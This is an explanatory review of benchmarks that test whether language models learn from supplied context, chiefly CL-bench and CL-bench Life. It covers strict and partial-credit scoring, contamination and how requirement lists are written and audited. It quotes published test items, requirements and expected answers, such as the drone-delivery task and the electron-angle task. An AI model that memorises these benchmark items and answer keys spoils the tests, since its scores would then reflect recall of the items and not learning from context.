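# Testing whether language models learn from new context, with strict and partial-credit scoring

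## What these benchmarks ask of a model

A context-learning benchmark tests whether a language model can learn from material supplied with a task, and use knowledge that was not in its training to do the task. The material might be the legal code of an invented country, the manual for a new product or several months of a group chat. Most established tests measure how well models reason with what they learned in training, but many of the jobs people now give models depend on documents no model has seen, such as a company's own procedures or the results of last week's experiment.

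The two main benchmarks of this kind are CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) and its companion, *CL-bench Life* (April 2026). Both attach a list of yes-or-no conditions to every task and credit an answer only if it meets all of them.

### A drone delivery

One CL-bench task is set at SkyNet Logistics, an invented drone operator. The model receives the manual for the fleet's software, which covers authentication, navigation, payload handling and safety. The model's job is to turn human operators' plain-language instructions into strict pseudocode, written as a sequence of function calls, and add a rationale. Its standing instructions require it to refuse unsafe requests and offer a compliant alternative that uses only functions in the manual.

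An operator then wants drone D-998 to carry an urgent load of Class-4 hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. The operator demands that the model call `force_launch_override()` to get around the safety checks. The manual has no such function, but it does include `Safety_request_airspace()`, which must be called for the flight to be legal.

Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, refused the override and correctly explained that the function is undocumented. It then wrote a safe alternative, but left out the airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. Dou and colleagues report that the answer met two of its four requirements. It scores 50% with partial credit and zero under CL-bench's own rule.

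A model can know about the airspace call only from the manual, so leaving it out is a failure to learn from the manual or to apply what it learned. The drone's number and the sector were in the operator's message, so omitting them looks more like carelessness with a request, which could happen in a task with no manual. Neither the score of zero nor the score of 50% distinguishes between these two kinds of defect.

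### The parts of a test item, and three ways to score it

In this case, the manual is the context, which is the material that carries the new knowledge, and the operator's request is the task. CL-bench usually also includes a system prompt with standing instructions, like the one about refusing unsafe requests. About half of the benchmark's tasks come in sequence, so that a later task builds on the solution to an earlier one.

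Each condition on the list is called a requirement (papers also say "rubric" or "criterion") and is written as a yes-or-no question. For example, one question in CL-bench is whether the response gives the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* as $447 million net or $533 million gross, the figures in one of the sources in the context. The drone task has only four requirements, while the average CL-bench task has 16.6 and the longest list has 114.

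A second language model, the judge, compares the answer with the list and marks each requirement yes or no. Both benchmarks use OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the judge. In the original procedure, the judge checks the whole list in one pass. *ContextGuard* (2026), a study of a method for auditing and revising answers, has the judge check each requirement separately three times and uses the majority verdict.

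Three different scores can come out of the same marks.

The strict score, often called the task-solving rate, is the share of tasks whose answer meets every requirement. *From Context to Skills* (2026) defines the score for a single task as the product of its requirement scores, each one for a pass or zero for a fail, so one failure makes the task's score zero.

The requirement average is the share of requirements that a model's answers meet. It gives credit for partly correct work, which is why the drone answer scores 50%.

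The threshold score is a middle option between strict and partial-credit scoring. The evaluator picks a percentage, say 60%, and calculates the share of tasks where the answer meets at least that percentage of the task's requirements. The drone answer would pass at 50% and fail at 60%. At 100%, the threshold score equals the strict score.

All three scores use the same yes-or-no marks, so an evaluator who keeps the marks can report any of the scores without rerunning the model.

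### What counts as context learning

Context learning means acquiring new knowledge from the context and applying it correctly, without any change to the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. According to Dou and colleagues, the model already has the ability to reason with this new knowledge. They also write that models must "internalize" the knowledge, though it is unclear what that would mean beyond giving correct answers.

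The definition overlaps with three more familiar abilities. Researchers already have many tests for these abilities, but Dou and colleagues argue that the tests are not enough.

The name is easy to confuse with in-context learning, the older term for picking up a pattern from a few examples. A prompt might show a model five customer complaints, each with a label, and then a sixth without one. The model infers from the examples what sort of answer to give. *Long-Context LLMs Struggle with Long In-Context Learning* describes a large test of this kind, with 28 to 174 possible labels and inputs of up to 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model has to read the entire input to find out what labels exist, but its answer is still a label. Dou and colleagues object that such examples mainly teach a task's format or a shallow rule of thumb, and that the model already had most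 of the knowledge behind the answer. A model given a manual, by contrast, has to work out from the description of each function which ones this delivery needs and in what order.

The distinction is less clear in the part of CL-bench that consists of raw data. There a model does have to find a pattern in examples, such as a table of an electron's positions over time, but it must use them to find a physical law or quantity and then apply it.

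Retrieving a fact from a long document is closer to learning from context. A typical test hides a sentence in a very long text and asks a question that the sentence answers. Dou and colleagues object that long-document tests mostly measure retrieval or reading comprehension, on fairly simple tasks. They also object that when a model must first find its own material with search tools and then fails, it is hard to tell whether it found the wrong material or failed to learn from the right material. Both of their benchmarks therefore give the model everything it needs.

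*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that a retrieval test would miss. A model receives 40,000 tokens of documentation and a short request to log anomalies in a stream of events. It finds the fact it needs, which is that an event number is missing. But the documentation also requires a log entry for a skipped number to carry the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. An answer that reports the gap but omits the flag is wrong, and nothing in the request prompts the model to look for the flag.

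The drone answer may have failed in a similar way. Dou and colleagues describe it as a struggle to retrieve relevant content for a complex task. But they also note that Gemini 3 Pro's rationale mentioned an error code, ERR-1002, even though its workflow left out the airspace request. If the code belongs to that request, as their wording implies, the model had found the relevant part of the manual, and its main failure was not applying it.

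Zhong and colleagues have some broader evidence for the distinction. They tested twelve existing methods on CL-bench, many of which find or rearrange relevant passages. None of the twelve beat giving the model the full context by more than one percentage point.

The ability to read long contexts matters to some degree. In CL-bench, most models solve roughly 25–35% of tasks when the context is under 4,000 tokens and only 5–10% when it is over 32,000. *CL-bench Life* reports that GPT-5.4 did best on contexts above 32,000 tokens in the companion benchmark, so the pattern does not fully carry over. Longer contexts in CL-bench may contain more to learn, so the decline there is not clear evidence that length itself causes trouble. Dou and colleagues hold that handling long inputs is necessary but not sufficient for context learning.

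Dou and colleagues take the same view of following instructions, the third of these abilities. Standard tests of it set conditions that a program or a judge can check, such as a word limit or a prescribed layout. The question states these conditions, so the model doesn't have to discover them. Dou and colleagues add that explicit constraints are only one type of knowledge that a context can hold, alongside specialist facts and laws that a model must derive from data.

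This last contrast seems weaker than they make it sound. Zhong and colleagues sorted all of CL-bench's requirements by what they check, labeling a requirement only when two classifiers, a language model and a fixed set of rules, agreed. By that count, 55.4% of requirements broadly test compliance, meaning whether the answer follows some local rule about its form, procedure or checks, and 22.6% concern the facts it states. The rest were ambiguous.

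The rule-following group differs from an ordinary instruction-following test mainly in where the instructions are and whether anyone points to them. Only 23.3% of its requirements could be inferred from the user's request. For the rest, a model has to read the surrounding material to learn that the rule exists. Formatting in the narrow sense is also a minor part of the group, in which checks and edge cases make up the largest share, at 42.9%.

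### Who made the two benchmarks

Tencent's Hunyuan language-model team and Fudan University developed CL-bench. Specialists in the relevant fields created its 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 requirements. The contexts cover specialist knowledge, formal rule systems, procedures, and data or simulations whose workings the model must figure out. *Continual Learning Bench*, also shortened to CL-Bench, is a different benchmark that measures whether a system improves with experience across related tasks.

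The same two institutions made CL-bench Life, which has 405 context-task pairs and 5,348 requirements. It replaces well-organized professional documents with untidy records of everyday life: group chats in which people change their minds, scattered notes, bank statements, and workout logs. The model has to piece together new knowledge from fragments, often to work out who agreed to what or which plan is still current.

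Tencent has a stake in the results because its own models appear in both rankings. Dou and colleagues write that they finished the CL-bench data only after the Tencent models they tested had been released, so the data should not have leaked into those models' training. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, takes the results on its *CL-bench* reference page from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so the page is not an independent check.

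### Most of the requirements, but not all

The drone answer gets half credit under partial-credit scoring and none under strict scoring, and gaps like this are typical. In Zhong and colleagues' run of CL-bench, GPT-5.1 met 76.01% of requirements but solved 22.55% of tasks. On CL-bench Life, GPT-5.4 passes about 77% of tasks when it must meet at least 60% of a task's requirements, and 19% when it must meet all of them.

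Someone deciding whether to use such a model for real work would want to know which of these figures to believe, and whether they can rely on a model that meets most of the requirements.

Strict scoring can be too harsh. In the CL-bench electron task, the user asked for the angle at which the electron had entered a magnetic field. GPT-5.2 computed the correct angle but failed because it did not explain why it had assumed a particular orientation for the field and gave no units for the position variables. The instructions had asked for a brief justification, so the failure is fair by the benchmark's rules, but a physicist who needed the angle would have had it. The answer received the same zero as the drone workflow, which nobody could legally have flown.

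The requirement average is also unhelpful here because it weights every requirement equally. On a list of twenty, an answer missing only the airspace request would score 95%, the same as one missing only a unit. Whether 95% is good enough depends on which requirement is missing, and the person using the answer generally does not know. The drone operator would have received a well-reasoned refusal, followed by a plausible list of function calls with nothing to show that the airspace request was missing.

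## Choosing contexts the model cannot already know

If a context's content was in a model's training data, the model may answer correctly from memory, so a correct answer doesn't show that it learned from the context. A benchmark therefore needs material that was not in any model's training data. In CL-bench, experts invented some of the material and altered some real material. The rest is real but so specialized or so recent that training data barely cover it.

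### Invented, altered and little-known material

The surest way to choose a context the model doesn't already know is to invent one. Two examples from Dou and colleagues are a complete legal system for a fictional country, with its own precedents and principles, and a new programming language with its own syntax. No model could have memorized these before they were published.

Invented material may be simpler than real material. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026), a study of how to generate training data for learning from context, found that contexts language models write from scratch tend to be logically simple and similar to one another, and that models trained on them improve little. Human experts wrote CL-bench's contexts, so the finding doesn't apply to them directly. Still, a legal code written for a test is unlikely to have the exceptions and amendments that a real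 one accumulates.

Invented material is also rarely entirely new. In the drone task, a model might well guess that a legal flight needs airspace clearance, but it could not guess the name of the function that requests it.

Altering real material keeps more of the original's complexity. CL-bench's experts changed historical events, scientific and mathematical definitions, and technical specifications. The AllSpark Team used a language model to rewrite 3,515 public documents, including internet standards and court opinions, by renaming things, changing numbers, renumbering sections and reordering lists. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it. After the rewrite, its score without the document was close to zero because what it remembered no longer matched. This is only one check on one standard, but it suggests that fairly mechanical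 changes can keep a model from answering from memory.

The mismatch remains even when the model can read the altered document. If a model learned in training that the limit is 30 and the document gives it as 40, the model has to override what it learned. It may answer 30 even if it understood the document. Dou and colleagues treat such conflicts as an advantage, since a model that follows the altered version must be using the context. That seems right for many jobs, because a company's own procedures often depart from standard practice. But a failure on an altered context could mean either that the model did not learc the new rule or that it learned the rule and still applied the old one, and both failures get the same score.

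Niche and recent material, such as a newly released product manual or a new research finding, is the most realistic because nobody has to change it. It is also the hardest to be sure the model hasn't already seen. Dou and colleagues say only that such content is "largely not well-represented" in training data. The *Star Wars* requirement quoted earlier concerns the budget of a famous film, so a model may know something about the answer before it reads the source.

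Choosing recent documents also helps only for a while. A manual released in January 2026 was new to every model in the original CL-bench results, but it may be in the training data of a model released that autumn. Comparing that model with the earlier ones would then partly measure when each model's training data ended. The AllSpark Team prefers documents from the latest six months, which works only if someone keeps replacing them.

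Dou and colleagues report their results by category but not by how experts made the material new, so readers can't tell whether models do worse on altered contexts than on invented ones.

### What the 500 contexts contain

CL-bench sorts its contexts by the kind of knowledge they contain and what a model must do with it. The input lengths below include the system prompt and the task, but the context makes up most of each input.

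| Category | Examples of contexts | Contexts | Tasks | Mean input (tokens) | Longest input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Fictional legal systems, new financial instruments | 190 | 663 | 8.3K | 60.0K |
| Rule system application | Game rules, programming languages, technical standards | 140 | 566 | 12.2K | 62.2K |
| Procedural task execution | Product manuals, workflows | 100 | 471 | 8.5K | 58.5K |
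| Empirical discovery and simulation | Experimental data, simulated environments | 70 | 199 | 16.7K | 65.0K |
| All | | 500 | 1,899 | 10.4K | 65.0K |

The average input is roughly 8,000 English words. Every task counts equally, so the mix of categories affects the overall score. About a tenth of the tasks require a model to find a pattern in data or to reason inside a simulation. The rest require it to apply knowledge stated outright in the context.

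A context has 3.8 tasks on average and 12 at most. Dou and colleagues call tasks that build on earlier ones sequential. These make up 51.1% of all tasks and arrive over several turns of a conversation. A later task may rely on the "standard solutions" of earlier ones, which suggests that the conversation contains reference answers rather than the model's own attempts. If so, an early mistake does not affect later tasks. The reference answers would also become part of the context and could show the model what form a good answer takes.

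Experts spent about 20 hours on each context, including its tasks and requirements. The 500 contexts took about 10,000 hours in total, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person. The contexts are hard to replace once models have seen them, largely because of the work involved.

### Running the tasks without their contexts

Dou and colleagues checked that the tasks depend on their contexts by removing the contexts and testing how many tasks a model could solve from prior knowledge. They gave 1,000 randomly chosen tasks to GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, the best model in their ranking. It solved 0.9% of them, compared with 23.7% of the full benchmark when it had the contexts.

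*CL-bench Life* describes a similar test in which GPT-5.4 received only the user's final question. Its score fell from 19.3% to 1.7%, which is about seven of the 405 tasks. It fell by between 15 and 20 points in each of the three categories.

These results are good evidence that a model can't solve the tasks in full from memory, but weaker evidence that the tasks require much learning. A model can't know which restaurant a book club chose unless it sees the group chat, but finding the name there might take only careful reading. An ordinary reading-comprehension test on private documents would also produce a very low no-context score.

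How the testers removed the context also matters. About 59.8% of the tasks in CL-bench Life come at the end of a longer conversation between a user and an assistant, and the test dropped the earlier turns along with the rest of the context. Some of the final questions presumably made little sense on their own.

For CL-bench, Dou and colleagues do not say whether the system prompt stayed in place. In the electron task, that prompt requires the first line to name a "mode" of operation and all variables to be in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A model that never saw those instructions would probably fail no matter how much physics it knew.

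Some of the failures on the two benchmarks may also be answers that only pointed out that a document was missing. When the AllSpark Team ran questions without their documents, it told the model to answer as best it could from memory. Neither benchmark's description of its test mentions such an instruction.

### What a strict score of 0.9% leaves open

The main limitation comes from strict scoring, which fails a task for one missed requirement. A task can therefore score zero without the context even if only one requirement depends on it and the model could meet all the others from general knowledge or by following the user's request.

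If GPT-5.1 had missed only one requirement in each task it failed, and every task had the average of 16.6 requirements, it would have met about 94% of the requirements and still had a strict score of 0.9%. The real figure is surely much lower, but the published result does not rule out 94%. A reader who sees only the 0.9% may conclude that the model could do almost nothing without the context.

Some requirements are easy to meet without learning anything. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) classified the 791 requirements in *GDP.xlsx* by form. In this benchmark of questions about professional spreadsheets, about a third of the requirements forbid a particular error, apply only if the answer mentions a certain item, or permit something. An empty response would meet nearly all of these, or about 33% of all requirements, but it would pass no task under strict scoring because every task's list also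 has at least one requirement to state something.

CL-bench's lists have a different make-up, so the 33% figure does not apply to them. But about 13% of all the benchmark's requirements are rule-following ones that Zhong and colleagues counted as inferable from the user's request alone. The 13% excludes any factual or ambiguous requirements that a model could also meet without the context.

The average share of requirements a model meets without the context would show how large this head start is, but neither of the two benchmark papers reports it. Zhong and colleagues repeat CL-bench's strict result without adding an average.

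The AllSpark Team comes closest, with a filter on its own training questions. A model answers each question with and without the document, and a judge calculates the share of requirements each answer meets. The team keeps a question only if the model meets at least 60% of the requirements with the document and at most 30% without it, with a gap of at least 40 percentage points. It allows up to 30% because the model can meet requirements about format or tone, and those that forbid made-up facts, without the document. On the first attempt, 32.5% of the generated questions failed the filter, though some failed because they were too hard even with the document. The team reports the cutoffs and the rejection rate, but not the average scores with and without the document.

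A benchmark could adopt the same measurement with little extra work, since the judge already marks every requirement. The result would change how one reads published averages. In Zhong and colleagues' run, GPT-5.1 met 76.01% of requirements with the context. If it would have met 30% without the context, the context added about 46 points. If it would have met 60%, the context added only about 16, and most of the 76.01% would not come from context learning.

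### Everyday records and images

Many of the contexts in CL-bench Life are new to models because they are the kind of record that people don't publish. Annotators drew the contexts from private sources, public sources and newly written material, and removed sensitive information. Public material such as forum threads could already be in training data, so it is especially useful to test whether a model can answer those tasks without the context.

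One task uses a long group chat about a "fancy" book club dinner in November. The date and venue change as members raise conflicting constraints, and some update their attendance in passing. The model has to work out the final date and place, and who settled the arrangements. This is difficult because the model must decide which of many scattered and partly outdated messages still hold, though the task involves no new rule or concept.

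The benchmark has 405 contexts, each with one task, split equally among conversations, fragmented notes and revisions, and records of behavior such as game logs or bank statements. The contexts average 19.4K tokens, nearly twice CL-bench's average input. Behavioral records account for most of the difference, averaging 32.5K tokens and reaching 170.8K. Each context and its task took about 13 hours of expert work, more per task than in CL-bench, where several tasks share each context.

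*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to images. Its 3,443 questions cover material such as subway maps, scientific figures, financial reports and sports scenes. It groups them by whether a model must find evidence in the context, apply new information using skills it already has, or learn new knowledge. Only 677 questions, about a fifth, belong to the last group. More than three-quarters of all the questions come from existing public benchmarks, which some models may have seen in training.

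CLBench-V has no single scoring rule:

- For multiple-choice questions, a program extracts the chosen option and compares it with the key.
- Numerical answers must match exactly or fall within a tolerance, or the score depends on the size of the error.
- For subway routes, a program checks the endpoints, lines and transfers.
- A language model judges most open-ended answers.
- When the task is to list a paper's findings, the score is the number of correct findings minus the number of unsupported ones, divided by the number in the reference list, with a minimum of zero. A model that gets four of five findings right and adds two unsupported ones scores 0.4.

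All-or-nothing requirements apply only to 96 tasks taken from CL-bench, with their tables turned into images. Four of the six models solved none of these tasks, and the best, Qwen3.6-27B, solved nine.

The overall score averages these different measures, weighted by the number of questions. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, one of the four models that solved none of the CL-bench tasks, has the highest score, 0.2847. Two of the 14 datasets, one of multiple-choice questions on scientific figures and one on listing a paper's findings, account for about three-quarters of its total. It scored zero on the financial reports because they were too long for it to process. The 0.2847 isn't directly comparable to CL-bench's 23.7% because only the latter is a share of tasks solved.

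The findings task is also an odd fit for context learning. Wei and colleagues chose recent medical papers to limit leakage. They gave the model only the text before each paper's results section and asked what the results would support. A model may do well by forecasting from what it already knows about medicine, whereas CL-bench requires the context to contain all the new knowledge a task needs.

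### After the data are public

CL-bench's contexts, tasks and requirements are all available online. As a precaution, its makers finished the data after the tested Tencent models came out, but models trained since may have been trained on it. Zhong and colleagues note that the license allows use only for evaluation. This gives honest developers a reason to exclude the data, but copies could still end up in a large web crawl.

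A leaked context defeats the purpose of the test because its contents are no longer new to the model. A leaked list of requirements is probably worse, because it spells out obligations that the user never mentions, such as an exact flag in a log entry. Noticing these obligations is much of the difficulty in CL-bench.

Scores so far don't suggest wholesale leakage. In September 2026, the AllSpark Team reported 27.6% on CL-bench and 21.5% on CL-bench Life for Hy4-preview, the strongest model in its comparison. The best scores originally reported were 23.7% and 19.3%, respectively. Ordinary progress could easily explain increases of that size, but a partial leak could too.

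The published no-context results apply only to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, so it makes sense to repeat the test on each new model. The strict score is insensitive here too, because a model that had already learned parts of many contexts might go from meeting 30% of requirements without context to 60% and still solve almost no tasks in full. The average share of requirements met would show the change much sooner.

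Garre and colleagues published three of their benchmark's 70 tasks and kept the rest secret. The public tasks carry a request not to train on them and a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove the data before training. Secrecy prevents outsiders from inspecting the hidden requirements. Zhong and colleagues could classify every requirement in CL-bench only because the whole list was public. The secrecy is also incomplete, since testing a company's model through its online service means sending the tasks to that company.

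A public benchmark could stay useful for longer if its makers altered a context once it had leaked. They could rename its entities and change its numbers, as the AllSpark Team did with public documents, and release the new version. They would have to revise the tasks and requirements to match, and check that the altered rules are still consistent. This would probably take less expert time than the 20 hours needed to start again.

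## Writing the requirements an answer must meet

Many tasks in CL-bench have more than one good answer, and a program with fixed rules can't recognize them all. Dou and colleagues therefore had experts write what a good answer needs as a list of yes-or-no requirements. Reviewers then double-checked the requirements and inspected random samples.

### What the requirements check

The requirements cover six kinds of correctness. The examples below come from published tasks, though their match to each kind is approximate because Dou and colleagues don't label individual requirements by kind.

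| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts | Gives gallium production in 2023 as 450 tons a year |
| Calculation | Finds that an electron's velocity along a magnetic field is about 8.91 × 10⁶ |
| Judgment | Recognizes that a legal excerpt doesn't identify the corporation it mentions |
| Procedure | Includes the airspace request in a drone's workflow |
| Completeness | Has entries for both demand and recycling in a simulation |
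| Format | Sets the final equations in LaTeX's display style |

In the gallium task, the model reads a research article about the metal and sets the starting values for a simulation of its supply. An answer can meet several of the task's 14 requirements just by leaving something out. For example, one forbids numbers that aren't in the article, and another forbids revealing the system prompt. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking met all 14 requirements.

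*CL-bench Life* specifies that requirements must be accurate, objective and self-contained. Writers should not add demands that have no basis in the task, and should avoid subjective judgment whenever possible.

The judge in CL-bench Life sees the answer and the list of requirements, but not the context or the task. Each requirement therefore has to include the facts needed to check it. One requirement, for example, lists the total gold of all ten participants in a game at the five-minute mark.

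Writing the correct answer into a requirement can be unfair if the task has more than one reasonable reading. In one task, a user supplies four months of bank statements and asks which recurring expense hurts her savings most. The answer is convenience stores, but it is debatable whether cash withdrawals at those stores count. The requirements therefore give the correct totals both with and without those withdrawals. GPT-5.4 identified the right expense, but its totals were wrong either way.

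### Why the number matters

The number of requirements varies a lot between tasks. The last column below shows the average strict score across the ten models in CL-bench's original ranking.

| CL-bench category | Requirements | Mean per task | Most in one task | Average strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | 11,099 | 16.7 | 74 | 18% |
| Rule system application | 8,286 | 14.6 | 75 | 17% |
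| Procedural task execution | 9,486 | 20.1 | 59 | 19% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 2,736 | 13.7 | 114 | 12% |
| All | 31,607 | 16.6 | 114 | 17% |

CL-bench Life's 5,348 requirements average 13.2 per task, and the lists range from 2 to 40.

A longer list is harder to pass even if every requirement is equally easy. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, and meeting one doesn't affect its chance of meeting another. Its chance of meeting all *n* requirements is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 81% for a list of 4, 49% for 14, 36% for 20 and 0.3% for 114.

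Real failures are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. In the run by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5.1 met 76% of requirements. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed about 1% of tasks with 17 requirements, but it passed 22.55% of all tasks. Some of the difference comes from tasks with fewer requirements. The rest suggests that failures cluster, so that some answers miss many requirements and others miss none.

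The number of requirements also doesn't explain why some categories are harder than others. Procedural tasks have the most requirements and the highest average score, while empirical tasks have the fewest requirements and the lowest average score. Finding a law in raw data is presumably hard enough to keep scores low even when an answer has fewer requirements to meet.

A task is harder when an answer must get more things right, and that number may differ from the number of items on the list. The gold requirement, for example, contains ten figures. Splitting it into ten requirements would not change the strict score, because an answer would still need all ten. It would change the requirement average, because an answer with nine correct figures would get credit for nine requirements instead of none.

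Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured this effect on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark that gives partial credit. They split its bundled requirements and had the same judges regrade the same answers from six models. Splitting "all of the following" requirements raised every model's score by 1.3 to 2.7 points, while splitting "at least one of the following" requirements lowered scores by 2.4 to 4.5 points. The ranking of the models didn't change. Under strict scoring, splitting an "at least one of the following" requirement would make every alternative compulsory, so an author should never do it.

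### The electron's angle

It can be hard to decide whether a requirement is fair, as CL-bench's electron task shows. GPT-5.2 failed the task despite finding the right angle. The data give the electron's position (x, y and z) at a series of times (t), and the user wants the angle at which it enters the magnetic field, to three significant figures.

An electron in a uniform magnetic field moves along the field at a constant speed while circling around it. The tangent of the entry angle is the speed around the field divided by the speed along it. GPT-5.2 assumed that the field ran along the z-axis and estimated both speeds from the first time step. It got 4.54 × 10⁶ meters per second around the field and 8.91 × 10⁶ along it, which gives the correct angle of 27.0°.

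The task has 13 requirements:

| What they check | Number | Basis in the published task |
|---|---|---|
| An answer of 27.0°, to exactly three significant figures | 2 | The user's question |
| Formulas, intermediate velocities and visible working | 8 | The system prompt requires a brief rationale for derived values, but doesn't prescribe a method |
| The assumed direction of the field, with a reason | 1 | The same instruction, and the position data |
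| The assumed units of each column | 1 | None in the lines shown |
| Final equations in LaTeX's display style | 1 | The system prompt's typesetting rules |

The answer failed only because it left out the units and the reason for the field's direction, so it seems to have met 11 of the 13 requirements, or 85%.

It seems fair to fail the answer for assuming the field's direction without giving a reason. The reason is plain in the data, where z grows by the same amount at every step while x and y trace a circle, although an assumed direction is arguably not one of the "values or forms derived" that the system prompt requires the model to justify. The requirement also helps show whether the model learned from the data. Textbooks usually put the field along the z-axis, so a model could assume this direction and get 27.0° without checking the data. A reason based on the z column would be evidence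 that it had checked.

The units requirement is harder to defend. In the part of the system prompt that Dou and colleagues print, units appear only in a typesetting rule, though one of the lines they left out may require units. The data columns have no units either. GPT-5.2 gave its time step in seconds and its velocities in meters per second, which implies that the positions are in meters. The angle depends only on the ratio of two velocities, so it would be 27.0° whether the positions were in meters or miles.

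Dou and colleagues call the two failures "violations of scientific communication norms and rubric expectations", not numerical errors. A model knows the norms of scientific writing from its training, so leaving out the units is weak evidence about whether it can learn from a context.

The list of 13 requirements also omits the system prompt's explicit instruction to give a reason for the "mode" of operation the model selects. GPT-5.2 named its mode but gave no reason.

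Several requirements also make the answer depend on using one particular method. A physicist could get the same 27.0° by measuring the radius of the electron's circle and the time the electron takes to go around it, but that answer would fail the requirements to calculate the x and y velocities at the first time step.

### Fair demands or the author's expectations?

One view is that a usable answer must show the reasons behind it and follow the rules of the setting where people will use it. A reader can't check a bare number, and a company that sets a format for its log entries may have software that depends on that format. Following arbitrary rules, such as the exact wording of a log flag, is also good evidence of context learning because a model can't guess them.

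Zhong and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They checked whether CL-bench's 17,502 rule-following requirements have a basis in the task or context, and found one for 95.5%. The material states the rule explicitly for 71.6% of the requirements. Another 21.1% follow from checks the material describes, and the rest of the 95.5% follow from examples or repeated conventions. Only 70 requirements (0.4%) had no basis, and the excerpts for the remaining 718 were too short to judge. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the requirements are obligations a model can learn, not hidden preferences of the evaluator.

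The opposing view is that some requirements test what their author expected to see, whether or not the task called for it. Dixit and Hosseini argue more generally that having a physician write a requirement may ensure that it is medically correct, but not that it measures the right thing. Two other published CL-bench tasks suggest that the problem goes beyond the electron example.

In the first, a user supplies part of Ontario's elevator regulations and asks who "the Corporation" is. GPT-5.1 named the Technical Standards and Safety Authority, adding that the excerpt doesn't define the term and that the name came from its own knowledge, which the system prompt allows if the model discloses it. One requirement calls for the exact name, and another calls for a statement that the excerpt doesn't identify the Corporation. GPT-5.1 came close to satisfying both, but Dou and colleagues fault it for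 using outside knowledge and for not distinguishing the Corporation's duties from those of "the director", a distinction the user hadn't asked for. Because the name isn't in the excerpt, the requirement to give it tests prior knowledge, which CL-bench was designed to exclude.

In the second example, the system prompt makes JSON, a structured data format, the default unless the user explicitly requests something else. The user asks only, "What can be inferred from this dataset?" Yet the requirements specify plain text with bold headers. Doubao 1.6 Thinking, a ByteDance model, answered in JSON. Its answer missed some of the required content, so it would have failed in any format, but even an otherwise perfect JSON answer would have failed. An earlier message may have asked for plain text, though the published example doesn't show one.

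Dou and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how models behave, so they don't show how common such flaws are. The audit by Zhong and colleagues suggests that requirements with no basis in the context are rare. But it covers only the 55% of requirements that clearly concern rules, and a requirement can have a basis in the context without mattering.

Strict scoring also makes rare flaws matter more, because an error rate of a few percent among requirements can become a much larger one among tasks. If the 70 requirements with no basis were all in different tasks, they would affect 3.7% of the benchmark's tasks. If the 718 unjudged requirements also had no basis and were each in a different task, the total would be 41%. The true figure is probably much closer to 3.7%.

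### Audits of other benchmarks

Human reviewers of other benchmarks have found a moderate number of problems in the requirements. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 draft requirements and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about one for every eight requirements. For *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, two people reviewed the list of requirements for each of 180 tasks. They judged that the vast majority of the lists fit the ability being tested, covered the key conditions for success and relied on evidence the judge could see. However, they assessed each list as a whole, which is a more lenient test than checking each item.

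Audits by language models find far more problems. Dixit and Hosseini used five models to audit the 1,135 physician-written requirements in HealthBench Professional. By majority vote, the models flagged 55.9% as testing the wrong thing or being stricter than the prompt justified, and 11.3% as bundling several demands. They also flagged 89.1% of the conversations as lacking a requirement for something the prompt implied.

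These percentages are probably too high. The five models rarely agreed on which requirements were flawed, and no human checked their verdicts. Their agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the flaw, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, planted known flaws in copies of 60 expert-written lists of requirements and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the flaw in each. It judged only 18% of the untouched lists to be sound. When it said a list tested the wrong thing, that flaw had been planted only a third of the time. Some of the untouched lists may have had real flaws, but a model's verdict still seems more useful for choosing which requirements a person should check than for estimating how many are bad.

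### Auditing a list

A benchmark builder can put four questions to each requirement.

1. Is it stated or derivable? The auditor should be able to point to the line in the request, system prompt or context that justifies it. If there is no such line, the author should drop the requirement or add the missing instruction. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from everyday life and work, labels each of its 4,014 requirements as explicit or implicit in the user's query. Such labels would let a reader see how many failures involve something the user never mentioned.

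2. Is it independent of the others? Aich and colleagues suggest removing a requirement and asking whether the list still checks the same things. In the electron task, an answer that gives 27.0° has already met the requirement for three significant figures. Such overlap makes no difference to the strict score if the judge is accurate, but it makes one mistake count twice in the requirement average. A requirement can depend on another without duplicating it. A file must be valid JSON before it can have the right fields, for example, but a valid file may still lack them.

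3. Would a good expert's answer pass? An expert who hasn't seen the list should do the task, and the judge should mark the result. A requirement that good experts miss is probably too narrow. This would quickly expose the electron task's dependence on one method.

4. Is it essential? The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a measure for this in 1975. A panel votes on whether each item is essential, and the item's score is (*e* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2), where *e* is the number of "essential" votes and *N* is the size of the panel. With five experts, five votes give a score of 1, three give 0.2 and two give −0.2. Aich and colleagues used five expert personas played by a language model, which is cheaper than a real panel but less convincing.

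The auditor should then list everything the instructions call for and check that each item has a requirement. In the electron task, this would show that no requirement covers the reason for the mode.

A requirement that fails the fourth question can still be kept. OfficeTown marks some requirements as minor or optional, and *LifeSearch* makes a requirement optional if it names a specific example that the prompt didn't demand. In CL-bench, however, stating the units counts as much as giving the angle.

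### The missing human baseline

The third question is the hardest to answer for CL-bench because nobody has measured how well people do on it. Dou and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote the material can't be unbiased test-takers, while non-experts may lack the background to understand it. They suggest giving newcomers to a field the context and equal time to study it, but leave this to future work.

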